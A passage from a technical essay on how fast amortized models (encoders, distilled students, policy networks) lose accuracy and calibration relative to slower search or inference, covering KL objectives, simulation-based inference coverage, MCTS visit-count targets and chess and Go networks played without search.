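On digits, the encoder accounts for about half of the total error. On CIFAR it accounts for 72% with the simple family and 96% with the flexible one, so the error from answering at once grew with the difficulty of the images. The approximation gap stays small partly because training adapts the image model so that the chosen family can fit its posteriors.

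The larger encoder had 500 units per layer instead of 200, and it reduced the amortization gap in all four comparisons, but these used training images. On new clothing images, the larger encoder overfitted, and its answers were clearly worse than those of a smaller encoder with a flexible family. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) instead restricted the encoder by adding noise to its input, so that similar images had to get similar answers. The total gap fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on unseen MNIST digits and from 28.90 to 23.40 on a set of silhouettes, but it rose slightly on a third set, of characters from many alphabets. A student with more capacity can therefore match its training cases better and still do worse on new ones.

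For some problems, more capacity can't close the gap. *Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) shows when one shared function can match the best separate answer for every case. This is possible in simple hierarchical models, where each observation has its own hidden variable and observations are linked only through shared parameters, but not in hidden Markov models, where the hidden state changes over time and the right conclusion about one moment depends on what happened around it.

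Another option is to keep the encoder and add back some computation for each case. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, do this for models that describe how patients respond to a drug. The encoder proposes values for a patient's hidden parameters, and the algorithm weights each proposal by how well it explains that patient's data. They prove that the fitted model then converges to a point where no small change improves the true likelihood, regardless of how well the encoder was trained.

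### What the size of the gap leaves open

Cremer and colleagues did not measure calibration, and the amortization gap they measured doesn't determine it alone. If the true posterior is a bell curve, an encoder's answer that has the right width but is off-center by one standard deviation has a gap of 0.5 nats. So does a correctly centered answer with only 40% of the right width, which is severely overconfident, or with 177% of it, which is underconfident.

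The same ambiguity arises when a student learns how confident to be. Suppose two kinds of question are equally common. The teacher's answers are right 90% of the time on one kind and 50% on the other, and by working through each question it can tell which kind it has. The student gives the same answers but cannot tell the kinds apart in one pass, so it must state one confidence $p$ for both. Across the mixture, 70% of answers are right, and the expected log loss is

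$$-\bigl[0.7\log p + 0.3\log(1-p)\bigr],$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The student says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and has no resolution.

The student's log loss is 0.10 nats higher than the teacher's, which is the amortization gap in this example. Another student might have the same gap but tell the two kinds apart and be overconfident about both.

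| Student | Confidence on the 90% kind | Confidence on the 50% kind | Calibration error | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell them apart | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.10 nats |
| Tells them apart, overconfident | 98% | 73% | 15.5 points | 0.10 nats |

Adjusting the stated confidence after training can remove the second student's whole gap but cannot help the first, as with the overconfident and base-rate systems compared earlier. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) formalizes this by proving that if no gradual adjustment of a model's outputs would reduce its log loss by much, its calibration error is small, even if its loss is far from the lowest possible. This explains how a fast model can be well calibrated while missing much of what a search would find.

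*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) describes a case where the network's design forces this kind of pooling. A Gaussian process is a statistical method for estimating a curve from scattered measurements, and it gives the exact uncertainty at every point. A neural process is a network that learns to do the same in one pass, commonly by turning each measurement into a few numbers and averaging them over all measurements. In Young's smallest example, measurements at positions 0.10 and 0.90 produce the same average as measurements at 0.45 and 0.55, so the network has to give the same answer for both pairs. But the exact posterior variance is 0.30 for the first pair, which is spread out and more informative, and 0.94 for the second, which is bunched together.

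The remedy is to average products of the numbers as well, which preserves how spread out the measurements are. In a slightly larger example, this made the amortization gap ten times smaller with 100 measurements and fifty times smaller with 500. Adding capacity after the averaging step would not have helped, because averaging only the numbers had already discarded the information about their spread.

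Young also describes the opposite fault, in which the network states different uncertainties for cases that are equally uncertain. In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty depends on where the measurements are and not on their values. The network combines locations and values, so its stated uncertainty changes even when only the values change. In a trained network, this unwanted variation stayed at about the same level from 5 measurements to 1,000. Young notes that the values might carry useful information if the network had to handle many kinds of curve instead of one known kind.

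*CogFormer* (2026) trains one network to estimate the parameters of many variants of a model, and compares it with networks that each handle a single variant. The general network's calibration error was consistently minimal, but its posterior contraction, which measures how much the data narrow down the parameters, was lower by 2–4% in absolute terms. It also captured the relations between parameters less well, though more training simulations reduced that difference.

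### When pooling keeps calibration

The student in the example ends up at 70% only if its training targets preserve the teacher's uncertainty, either as probabilities (0.9 and 0.5) or as individual outcomes that are right at those rates. Both average to 0.7. If the developer instead records "right" whenever the teacher is at least 50% confident, the student learns to assign 100% confidence, like the earlier student trained only on final answers. Averaging also behaves differently when the teacher has seen information that the student will never have.

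The student also needs enough data. If the true success rate is 70%, the rate observed in ten examples will typically be off by about 14 points. A large network can be even further off if it memorizes how each training question turned out, which pushes its confidence toward 0 or 100%.

Finally, the student stays calibrated only if the mix of cases in use matches the mix in training. Suppose hard questions make up 80% of the cases after release instead of half. The success rate falls to $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 58\%$, but the student still assigns 70%. The teacher stays calibrated because it assigns 90% to easy questions and 50% to hard ones, whatever their proportions. Lost resolution can thus cause miscalibration later, even if the student doesn't change. A developer who tests only on the training mix will not detect the problem.

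Psychologists have proposed that people's judgments depend on the mix of cases in a similar way. In experiments, people sometimes neglect how common something is and sometimes give too little weight to new evidence. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Learning to Infer*, explain both errors by limited amortized inference. On their account, the brain learns a direct mapping from questions to probabilities. This mapping has limited capacity, so it becomes most accurate on the questions the brain meets most often. In their own experiment, changing the mix of questions changed which of the two errors people made.

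### How the training objective changes the spread

So far the student has minimized log loss against the teacher's outputs, which is the same as minimizing forward KL. With reverse KL, the same student does not say 70%. Minimizing the average reverse KL to the teacher's two distributions means averaging the log-odds of the teacher's probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \tfrac12\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} + \tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.5} = \log 3,$$

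which gives $p = 0.75$. The student is now overconfident by 5 points, although the teacher is calibrated and the data are unlimited. The effect grows when the teacher is nearly certain about some cases. If the two success rates are 99% and 50%, forward KL gives 74.5%, the true average, and reverse KL gives 90.9%.

The same thing happens with Young's two pairs of measurements. If they are equally common, the single bell curve that minimizes forward KL has a variance of 0.62, halfway between 0.30 and 0.94. The one that minimizes reverse KL has a variance of about 0.45, which is too narrow on average. A student that could distinguish the two cases would match the teacher exactly under either objective, so the error comes from the student's limited capacity, and the choice of objective determines whether it appears as overconfidence.

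The contrast is sharper when the posterior has two peaks. Suppose a robot's sensor measures its distance from a doorway as about 3 meters, with a standard error of 1 meter, but can't detect which side the robot is on. The posterior has equal peaks at $-3$ and $+3$, but the student can output only one bell curve.

Forward KL makes the student match the overall mean and variance, so its curve is centered on the doorway with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$ meters. Its 95% interval contains the robot's position 99.9% of the time, which is underconfident. But its 50% interval contains the position only 19% of the time, because the curve peaks at the doorway, where the robot rarely is. Reverse KL fits the student to one peak, say $+3$, with a standard deviation of about 1 meter. Its 95% interval then contains the position less than half the time, and it gives the other side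 almost no probability.

*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment of this form, with a two-peaked teacher and a one-peaked student. The student trained with reverse KL placed more confidence in the main peak than the teacher did. The paper's modified objective still favored the main peak, but without the excess confidence. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem with forward KL, which can make a student of limited capacity spread its probability too widely, so that it gives some probability to words that no sensible continuation contains.

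A language model chooses among discrete tokens and can put probability on several of them, so a single bell curve exaggerates its limits. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) studies the more realistic case and argues that reverse KL usually gives the student lower entropy than the teacher, but that when the teacher's probabilities are nearly flat, it behaves like forward KL and raises the student's entropy. In the paper's experiments with language models, reverse KL never raised entropy on average.

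A student with lower entropy than its teacher may be better calibrated if the teacher spreads its probability too widely. But many deliberating teachers are already overconfident after a single run of reasoning, and reverse KL would tend to increase that overconfidence.

### Overconfidence without reverse KL

Scientists often train networks with forward KL and still get overconfident answers. In simulation-based inference, they can simulate a process, such as an epidemic, but have no formula for inferring its parameters from observations. They draw parameters at random, run the simulator, and train a network on the resulting pairs of parameters and simulated observations. Given a real observation, the network outputs a posterior over the parameters. In the most common version, neural posterior estimation, the network minimizes log loss on the true parameters. With unlimited simulations and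 enough capacity, it would recover the exact posterior.

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested how far calibration falls short in practice. They applied seven methods to seven problems, including queues, predators and prey, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. Training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each method they measured expected coverage, which is how often the true parameters fall inside a region to which the method assigns a given probability. A 95% region should contain them 95% of the time.

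Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations, but running many did not guarantee good coverage. A network with few training pairs can fit them too closely and place narrow peaks around them, just as the student with ten questions could end up far from 70%.

Surprisingly, the amortized methods tended to be less overconfident than methods that fit each observation separately. The case-by-case methods were also approximations based on limited simulations, so this result does not show that skipping a search improves calibration. Some case-by-case methods use the results of each round of simulations to choose the next. If an early round wrongly excludes the true parameters, later rounds may never test them, and the method becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Tree searches and long reasoning could fail in a similar way.

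Amortized methods are also much easier to check. A trained network can process thousands of test cases with little extra computation, whereas a case-by-case method has to repeat its whole procedure for each one. Testing an amortized method on the shared problems took about 200 days of processor time, compared with 2,800 for a case-by-case method. Once testers know the true coverage, they can also correct the regions, for example by reporting the network's 98% region as a 95% region if it contains the truth 95% of the time.

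Hermans and colleagues found that averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently increased coverage, though the averages were still sometimes overconfident. Where the posteriors differ, the average is wider, so it reflects some of the uncertainty from limited training data. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a thesis that builds on this work, argues that an exact posterior is an unrealistic aim and that researchers should focus on avoiding overconfidence because it is more harmful than excessive caution.

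As a remedy, *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the network to minimize the worst loss it could have on any data close to the training simulations. In practice, this adds a penalty when a small change in the observation or the parameters would sharply change the loss, which discourages narrow peaks around the training pairs.

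They compared it with standard training and two earlier remedies on four problems. Standard training was overconfident on two of them, even with more simulations, and close to correct on average on the other two. The new method was slightly overconfident in one case, the predator-prey problem with 1,024 simulations. One earlier remedy was overconfident on two problems when simulations were scarce. The other avoided overconfidence on three of the four problems but often lost accuracy in doing so. In a test on simulated universes with only 900 training examples, standard training was severely overconfident and the new method came closest to correct coverage. They turned off early stopping, which normally limits overfitting, so standard training may do better in ordinary use.

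Like calibration error, coverage doesn't measure how informative a posterior is. Hermans and colleagues point out that a network that ignores the observation and always returns the prior, the distribution of parameters before any data, has perfect coverage. When Laplante and colleagues tuned their penalty, the error in 95% coverage kept falling as the penalty increased, even after the posteriors had become too wide to predict well. They therefore chose the penalty with a stricter measure that also counts excess caution as an error.

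Neither measure shows which part of a network has failed. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) proposes a test that distinguishes failures in the part that summarizes the observation from failures in the part that turns the summary into a posterior. If the summary is sound, retraining the second part may be enough to fix the network, but if the summary has dropped the information that separates a clear case from a doubtful one, the network has to process the observation again.

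## What a tree search passes on as a training target

The teachers considered so far gave probabilities for their answers. A tree search instead counts how often it tried each move, and developers divide each count by the total to get probabilities. A student that copies these probabilities learns how sure to be of each move only if the counts measure that.

### The training loop

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named the general method expert iteration. It trains a fast neural network, the apprentice, to imitate a slow tree search, the expert. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions. The expert searches each position and records a target, such as its chosen move. A new apprentice trains on these targets and then guides the next round of searches, which find better moves because they start from better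 suggestions.

DeepMind independently developed the same loop for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, then extended it to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network has two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, which the search uses as its prior, and the value head estimates the result of the game. For each move it plays, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and at each step follows the move $a$ with the highest score,

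$$q(a) + c \cdot \text{prior}(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $q(a)$ is the average value the search has found after move $a$, $n(a)$ is the number of simulations that went through that move, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $c$ is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. The second term favors moves with a high prior but few visits, and it shrinks as the visits add up. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value head evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the averages of all the moves leading to it.

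After the last simulation, the visit counts become the policy target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form:

$$\hat p(a) = \frac{n(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b n(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

With the temperature $\tau$ set to 1, these are the visit shares. The policy head trains on them with the cross-entropy loss described earlier. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) explains that the value head trains on the final result of the game, which becomes the target for every position in it. AlphaGo Zero used squared error for this, and some later programs use cross-entropy. Both are proper scoring rules, so the value head learns to predict the average result of games between players that search.

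### The chosen move or the full distribution

The expert can pass on its chosen move alone or the visit shares of all moves. If $a^*$ is the most visited move, the two losses are

$$-\log \pi(a^*) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sum_a \frac{n(a)}{N}\log \pi(a).$$

Suppose a position has two sensible moves, and the student gives 90% to one and 10% to the other. With the first loss, favoring the wrong move always adds 2.20 to the loss. With the second, it adds 2.20 times the difference between the two moves' visit shares. That is 1.98 if the search split its visits 95 to 5, but only 0.09 if it split them 52 to 48. A student with limited capacity trained on the second loss will therefore mainly learn positions where most visits went to one move, and make more errors where the visits were split almost evenly.

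Anthony and colleagues tested both targets on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They trained one network on each target, using 100,000 positions from a search with 10,000 simulations per move. The networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the chosen-move target and 47.7% for the full distribution. But the network trained on the full distribution was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, apparently because its errors were less serious. With a 50-point advantage, it would score about 57% in games against the other network.

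In these games, each network played its most probable move, so the result doesn't show which had the better probabilities. But the two targets train different levels of confidence, as in the arithmetic example. If the search favors the same kind of move by 52 to 48 in many similar positions, a student trained on the chosen moves learns to give that move nearly 100%, while one trained on the full distribution learns to give it 52%.

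### What a visit share measures

*Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games* (2019) states the usual interpretation, that a move's visit share is the probability the search assigns to playing it. This is how often a program would play the move if it picked moves at random in proportion to their visits, not how likely the move is to be the best one.

A move's visit count is some evidence that the move is good. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) explains that two-player programs usually play the most visited move instead of the one with the highest value, because a move with only a few simulations can look good by luck. In single-player problems, a good result found once can be repeated, so the paper's method trains on the highest-valued move alone, however few visits it had.

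Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the shares depend on. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short derivation. If $p(a)$ is the visit share, the score that guides the search is approximately

$$q(a) + L\,\frac{\text{prior}(a)}{p(a)}, \qquad L = \frac{c\sqrt N}{|A| + N},$$

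where $|A|$ is the number of legal moves. The search always tries the move with the highest score, which raises that move's share and so lowers its score. Over many simulations, the scores approach a common value $\alpha$. Setting them all equal to $\alpha$ and solving for the share gives

$$p(a) = \frac{L \times \text{prior}(a)}{\alpha - q(a)},$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the shares add up to one. Grill and colleagues prove that this is the policy that maximizes

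$$\sum_a p(a)\,q(a) - L \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{prior}\,\|\,p),$$

which is the estimated value minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty weakens as the number of simulations grows. If the value estimates stay fixed, the real shares (with one extra visit counted for each move) differ from this solution by at most $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$. With 30 legal moves and 800 simulations, that is 3.5 percentage points.

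Suppose two moves have estimated values of 0.6 and 0.5. The table shows their shares for two sets of priors and two values of $L$, which correspond to about 100 and 10,000 simulations when $c=1$.

| Prior of the 0.6 move | Prior of the 0.5 move | Simulations | $L$ | Share of the 0.6 move | Share of the 0.5 move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 100 | 0.1 | 71% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | about 10,000 | 0.01 | 95% | 5% |
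| 10% | 90% | about 100 | 0.1 | 32% | 68% |
| 10% | 90% | about 10,000 | 0.01 | 91% | 9% |

The value estimates are the same in every row, but the better move's share ranges from 32% to 95%, depending on how long the search ran and on the network's prior. If two moves have exactly the same value, their shares stay equal to their priors however long the search runs. A 90% share can therefore come entirely from a prior inherited from an earlier network.

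The formula also has no term for how reliable the value estimates are. If the estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 each have a standard error of 0.1, the first move has about a 76% chance of being better. If the standard errors are 0.01, it is almost certainly better. With equal priors and $L = 0.1$, the formula gives the first move a 71% share in both cases.

Extra simulations lower $L$ and usually make the estimates more reliable, but the two effects happen at very different rates. Frankston and Howard apply the selection rule to two slot machines that pay 1 or −1, one winning 60% of the time and the other 40%. The search keeps trying the worse machine, whose share of the simulations falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. With $c=1$ and 10,000 simulations, the formula gives it about 1.2%, or roughly 120 tries, yet typical results from that many tries would leave only a few chances in a million that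 it is the better machine.

Grill and colleagues propose training on the exact solution instead of the counts. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, this helped considerably when each search had only five simulations, too few to give precise shares. With 50 simulations, the change made no noticeable difference. The exact solution still depends on the prior and on $L$, so it isn't the probability that a move is best either.

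### Exploration in the target

AlphaZero also adds random noise to the priors at the start of each search, so that it sometimes examines moves to which the network gives low probability. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that this noise also disturbs the policy the search returns. The student then learns to predict visits that the search made only because of the noise.

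*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a program, KataGo, that removes many of these visits from the target. KataGo mixes 25% noise into its priors and guarantees each move it tries at least $\sqrt{2 \cdot \text{prior} \cdot N}$ of the search's $N$ simulations. A move with a noisy prior of 1% gets three or four of 600 simulations this way. After the search, KataGo subtracts the visits that the selection rule wouldn't have made. Wu argues that the amount of exploration that is best for a search need not be best for the network learning from it. A version of KataGo without the guaranteed simulations or the subtraction took about 1.25 times as long to train to the same strength. Because both were removed together, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the cleaner target.

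The temperature changes the target too. If three moves have 60%, 30% and 10% of the visits, setting $\tau$ to 0.5 makes their target probabilities 78%, 20% and 2%. Anthony and colleagues applied a temperature after training, when they used the network to guide new searches. They saw no reason why its probabilities should be on the right scale for this purpose, so they tuned the temperature for playing strength and settled on 0.1, which turns a 60–40 preference between two moves into 98–2. They could rescale the probabilities this way because the probabilities only had to guide the search well and did not have to be calibrated.

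*Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2019) compared the spread of a student's probabilities with that of the search it copied. The students were simple policies trained on visit counts in a range of board games, including Connect Four, Othello and Hex. In most stages of most games, the student had higher entropy than the search, meaning it spread probability more evenly across moves. One likely reason is the pooling described earlier. If the search splits its visits 90–10 in one position and 10–90 in another that looks the same to the student, the student learns 50–50 for both. The short training, at 200 games per run, may also have contributed.

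They also trained policies to maximize $\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)$, using the search's value estimates instead of its visits. These policies had much lower entropy, in many games closer to the search's own. The objective is highest when the policy gives 100% probability to the move with the highest value, even if that move leads by only 0.001, so the low entropy isn't evidence of well-founded confidence.

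### The search's spread in chess without search

The spread can be useful even if it isn't a measure of confidence. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) studied a chess network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. The network had trained on the visit counts of an AlphaZero-style search, and they wanted it to choose good moves in a single pass.

They argue that this training made the network explore as the search does. The selection rule keeps returning to any move with a substantial prior, so the visits cover several moves wherever more than one is reasonable. Cross-entropy training, which minimizes forward KL, then penalizes the network for giving any of those moves almost no probability. They didn't directly compare the network's spread with the search's, but their other results suggest that the network spreads its probability too widely for its probabilities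 to serve as a measure of confidence.

In one endgame, only one legal move gives checkmate, and the value head is almost certain of the win. The policy head gives that move a probability of 68.7% and gives 26.6% to a check that doesn't mate. Across 20,000 positions with a mate in one, the network's most probable move is right 99.94% of the time, but the geometric mean of the probability it gives to the mating moves is only 91.5%. If an operator read the policy head's output as the chance that its choice is right, the network would seem much less reliable than it is.

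Miłosz and colleagues then used the spread to improve the network through reinforcement learning. The network played itself without search, and training raised the probability of moves that led to better results. This method can reinforce only moves the network plays, so they added a forward KL penalty to keep some probability on every move the original network rated as promising. After 2,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 chess puzzles and from 77% to 81% on forced mates in four. The same version gained only about 12 Elo points in playing strength.

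The puzzle result doesn't show that the search's spread was necessary, because the standard way to encourage exploration, a bonus for spreading probability over all legal moves, gave the same 94.9% accuracy. The two methods differed in how much probability they left on the correct moves. Across all the puzzles, the original network gave the full solution a typical probability of 66%. Training with the forward KL penalty raised this to 76%, while the standard bonus cut it to 22%. With no penalty or bonus, puzzle accuracy was 94.1%, but the network put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of opening moves. These figures come from one training run per version, all starting from the same network.

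The original network's second and third choices also showed which errors training could fix. In 71% of the positions where it chose the wrong move, the right move was its second choice. The table shows how often training with the forward KL penalty corrected an error, for different probabilities the original network had given the right move.

| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Errors corrected |
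|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | none |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

The network's top choices alone would not separate these groups, so the policy head's probabilities can carry information about an error even when they are too spread out to be calibrated.

### What a policy head could be calibrated to

A policy head trained on the full distribution learns to predict visit shares. It is calibrated in this sense if a move to which it gives 30% receives, on average, 30% of the search's simulations. A developer can test this by running the search again, but the visit shares change with the number of simulations, the constant $c$ and the noise.

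Training on the moves the search chose gives the policy head's probabilities a clearer meaning. If the head gives a move 80%, the search should choose that move 80% of the time, and a developer can check this with standard measures such as expected calibration error (ECE). The probabilities still predict only what the search will choose, including any mistakes it makes.

An operator deciding whether to trust a move needs to know how likely the move is to be good, and neither target provides that. Testing a policy's probabilities as estimates of that likelihood requires an independent way to evaluate moves. Boige and colleagues use perfect solvers for Connect Four and small-board Hex to measure how much value a policy's moves lose. The same solvers could be used to measure how often a move with a policy probability of 80% is among the best available. The test would have to allow for ties.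 If two moves both win, a policy head can reasonably give each 50%, and a system that requests help whenever its top move is below 70% would then do so unnecessarily.

The search's value estimates would reveal such a tie, but standard training doesn't give them to the policy head. A 71–29 split between two moves with equal priors can mean a value difference of 0.10 after about 100 simulations, or of only 0.01 after about 10,000. With the prior and the number of simulations, one could calculate the difference from the shares, since $\alpha - q(a) = L \times \text{prior}(a)/p(a)$, but the student receives neither. Saving the value estimates would be easy. Soemers and colleagues stored one per move with each position.

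Averaging also hides disagreement between the lines the search examined. A move may have a value of 0.6 because every line after it was worth about 0.6, or because half were worth 1.0 and half 0.2. The second estimate is much less settled, and a longer search could change it substantially. The average doesn't show whether the leading move changed late in the search either. The visit shares may reflect some of this information indirectly, but mixed with the effects of the prior and the budget.

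The value head learns one expected result for the whole position, so it doesn't fill this gap. Its training signal is also noisy because each game has only one result. On solved games, Boige and colleagues found that a network trained on values from a one-move lookahead learned more accurate values than their version of AlphaZero, which trained on final results.

KataGo's network is trained to predict some of the missing statistics. Wu gave it one output for the standard deviation of the final score and four for how much the search's value for a position will vary at different numbers of simulations. A system with outputs like these could estimate in a single pass whether a search is likely to change its assessment, and skip the search if not.

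## Chess and Go networks played without search

A network trained on a search's results can also play without searching, by choosing the move it rates highest. The resulting drop in playing strength shows how much of the search the network failed to learn. Most of the evidence from chess and Go concerns playing strength, which is easy to measure, but several studies also report the networks' estimated chances of winning.

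### Training on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment in chess, reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, to evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken one computer 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the evaluations without searching. The largest had 270 million parameters. To choose a move, the system runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value.

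The largest model reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because people resign lost games that a program would play on, programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and ratings from the two groups are hard to compare. In their own tournament between programs, the model was rated 2299 and its teacher 2711. With that difference, the model would score about 9% against its teacher.

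The student's predictions look like win probabilities, but they are predictions of what Stockfish would output. Stockfish scores a position in hundredths of a pawn, and a fixed formula from Lichess turns the score $s$ into a percentage:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368\,s}}.$$

A three-pawn advantage in Stockfish's score converts to a 75% chance of winning. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, put the chance at over 99% for the same score. The difference presumably reflects who is playing, since people often fail to win such positions and top programs rarely fail. A student network could therefore predict the percentages derived from Stockfish's scores perfectly and still be badly calibrated about the results of its own games.

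For each move, the student divides the range from 0 to 100% into 128 bins and gives each bin a probability. These probabilities can show how uncertain its prediction of Stockfish's evaluation is, which an average would hide. The system doesn't use this information, because it chooses moves by the average alone. Ruoss and colleagues tested how well the student chose and ranked moves, but not whether Stockfish's evaluations fell in each bin as often as the student predicted.

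They also compared three versions of a 9-million-parameter model. One learned to predict the value of each move, one the value of the position, and one only Stockfish's preferred move.

| Target | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's move chosen | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
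| Preferred move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The same games supply about 30 times as many move values as position values. With 40 million examples for each target, training on move values was no longer better than training on position values, but the network trained on preferred moves was still about 250 points behind.

Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the missing information about the other moves, and suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. Part of the gap may instead come from computation, because the two value-based versions run the network about 30 times per turn, once for each legal move, while the third runs it once. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero trained their policy heads on full distributions of visits, but in the tournament those heads were still 215 and 126 points weaker than the same programs' value heads, which also evaluated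 every legal move.

### Where the chess student fails

In some won positions, the student could not finish the game. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the training data record every such case as a 100% chance of winning. The student therefore can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It also has no record of its previous moves, so it may begin one winning plan, switch to another, and then draw or lose through a small mistake.

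A value of 100% is accurate for each of these moves, so the student isn't overconfident about any single position, but its values don't show which move makes progress. Ruoss and colleagues solved this by using search to finish games the student is winning easily. If the student rates its five best moves above 99%, the system checks them with Stockfish and plays Stockfish's choice.

Other failures occur because the student's input includes the current board but not the history of the game. The student therefore can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. The developers added a rule that sets the value of any such move to 50%, but the student still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

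Strong players who reviewed the student's games found that most of its losses to programs each came from a single tactical blunder. In one game, it captured a knight with its rook and rated its position as better, while Stockfish rated the opponent's as better. On its next move, the student also rated the opponent's position as better. Looking slightly further ahead might have corrected its confidence.

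### How much strength search adds

The tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela, with and without search. In the table, "value head" means that the network evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best one.

| Program | Policy head alone | Value head | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

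Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy head and 566 to Leela's. Networks designed for chess have since reduced the gap a little. Monroe and Chalmers trained a transformer with 243 million parameters on 500 million games of search-guided self-play. Its policy head reached 2347 in a single pass, 48 points above the largest model by Ruoss and colleagues, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. That is still about 500 points below Leela with 400 simulations. In 2026, Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network using reinforcement learning without search, which added only about 12 points.

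*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) estimates how much search adds to KataGo's strength. It puts KataGo without search at about 2738 on a rating scale for professional players, the level of a weak professional. Eight simulations per move add about 325 points, enough to place KataGo among the world's top 500 players. With 512 simulations per move, the total gain is 1,762 points, which puts KataGo more than 600 points above the best human.

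These figures are approximate. Wang and colleagues had no games between KataGo and rated professionals, so they added up rating differences along a chain of other programs, starting from one that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This method works only if a player who beats a strong opponent also beats weaker ones. Their experiments, described below, produced a program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

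The gap in strength between playing with and without search can shrink as a network learns more from search. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) gave networks from three stages of one training run the same tree search, with 800 iterations per move on a 9×9 Hex board. Search added 481 Elo points to the earliest network, 244 to one from about halfway through, and 171 to the last. Some of this decline may be due to the small board, where a network can come close to perfect play and have little left to gain.

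None of these differences measures calibration. A player with a rating advantage of $d$ points has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

By this formula, KataGo without search would win about one game in 25,000 against itself with 512 simulations. If it predicted that rate before each game, it would be perfectly calibrated but play no better. Its value head would instead start near 50%, because it learned from games in which both sides searched. That prediction would be far too high for this match but reasonable for two equal players. Testing whether removing search harms calibration requires comparing the win probabilities themselves.

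### Win probabilities before and after search

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a position that a chess network rated almost exactly even, at 0.004 on a scale from −1 (Black is winning) to 1 (White is winning). Joshi gives its objective value, presumably found by a much longer search, as −0.82. Counting a draw as half a win, these values correspond to expected scores for White of 50% and 9%. After one more move, the network's own rating was −0.34, so a little lookahead would have corrected part of the error.

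Joshi found this position with a search modified to look for moves that a very short search overrates, so the example can't show how common such errors are. Training may have failed to remove this one because the standard search ranked a different move higher, so the training games would rarely have included positions like it.

More search doesn't always improve the estimate. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela reached a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish estimated its advantage at seven pawns, and its estimate stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. Without search, Monroe and Chalmers' largest network gave the same position a 76.3% chance of a draw. A student network trained on Stockfish's evaluation of this position would have become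 more confident and less accurate.

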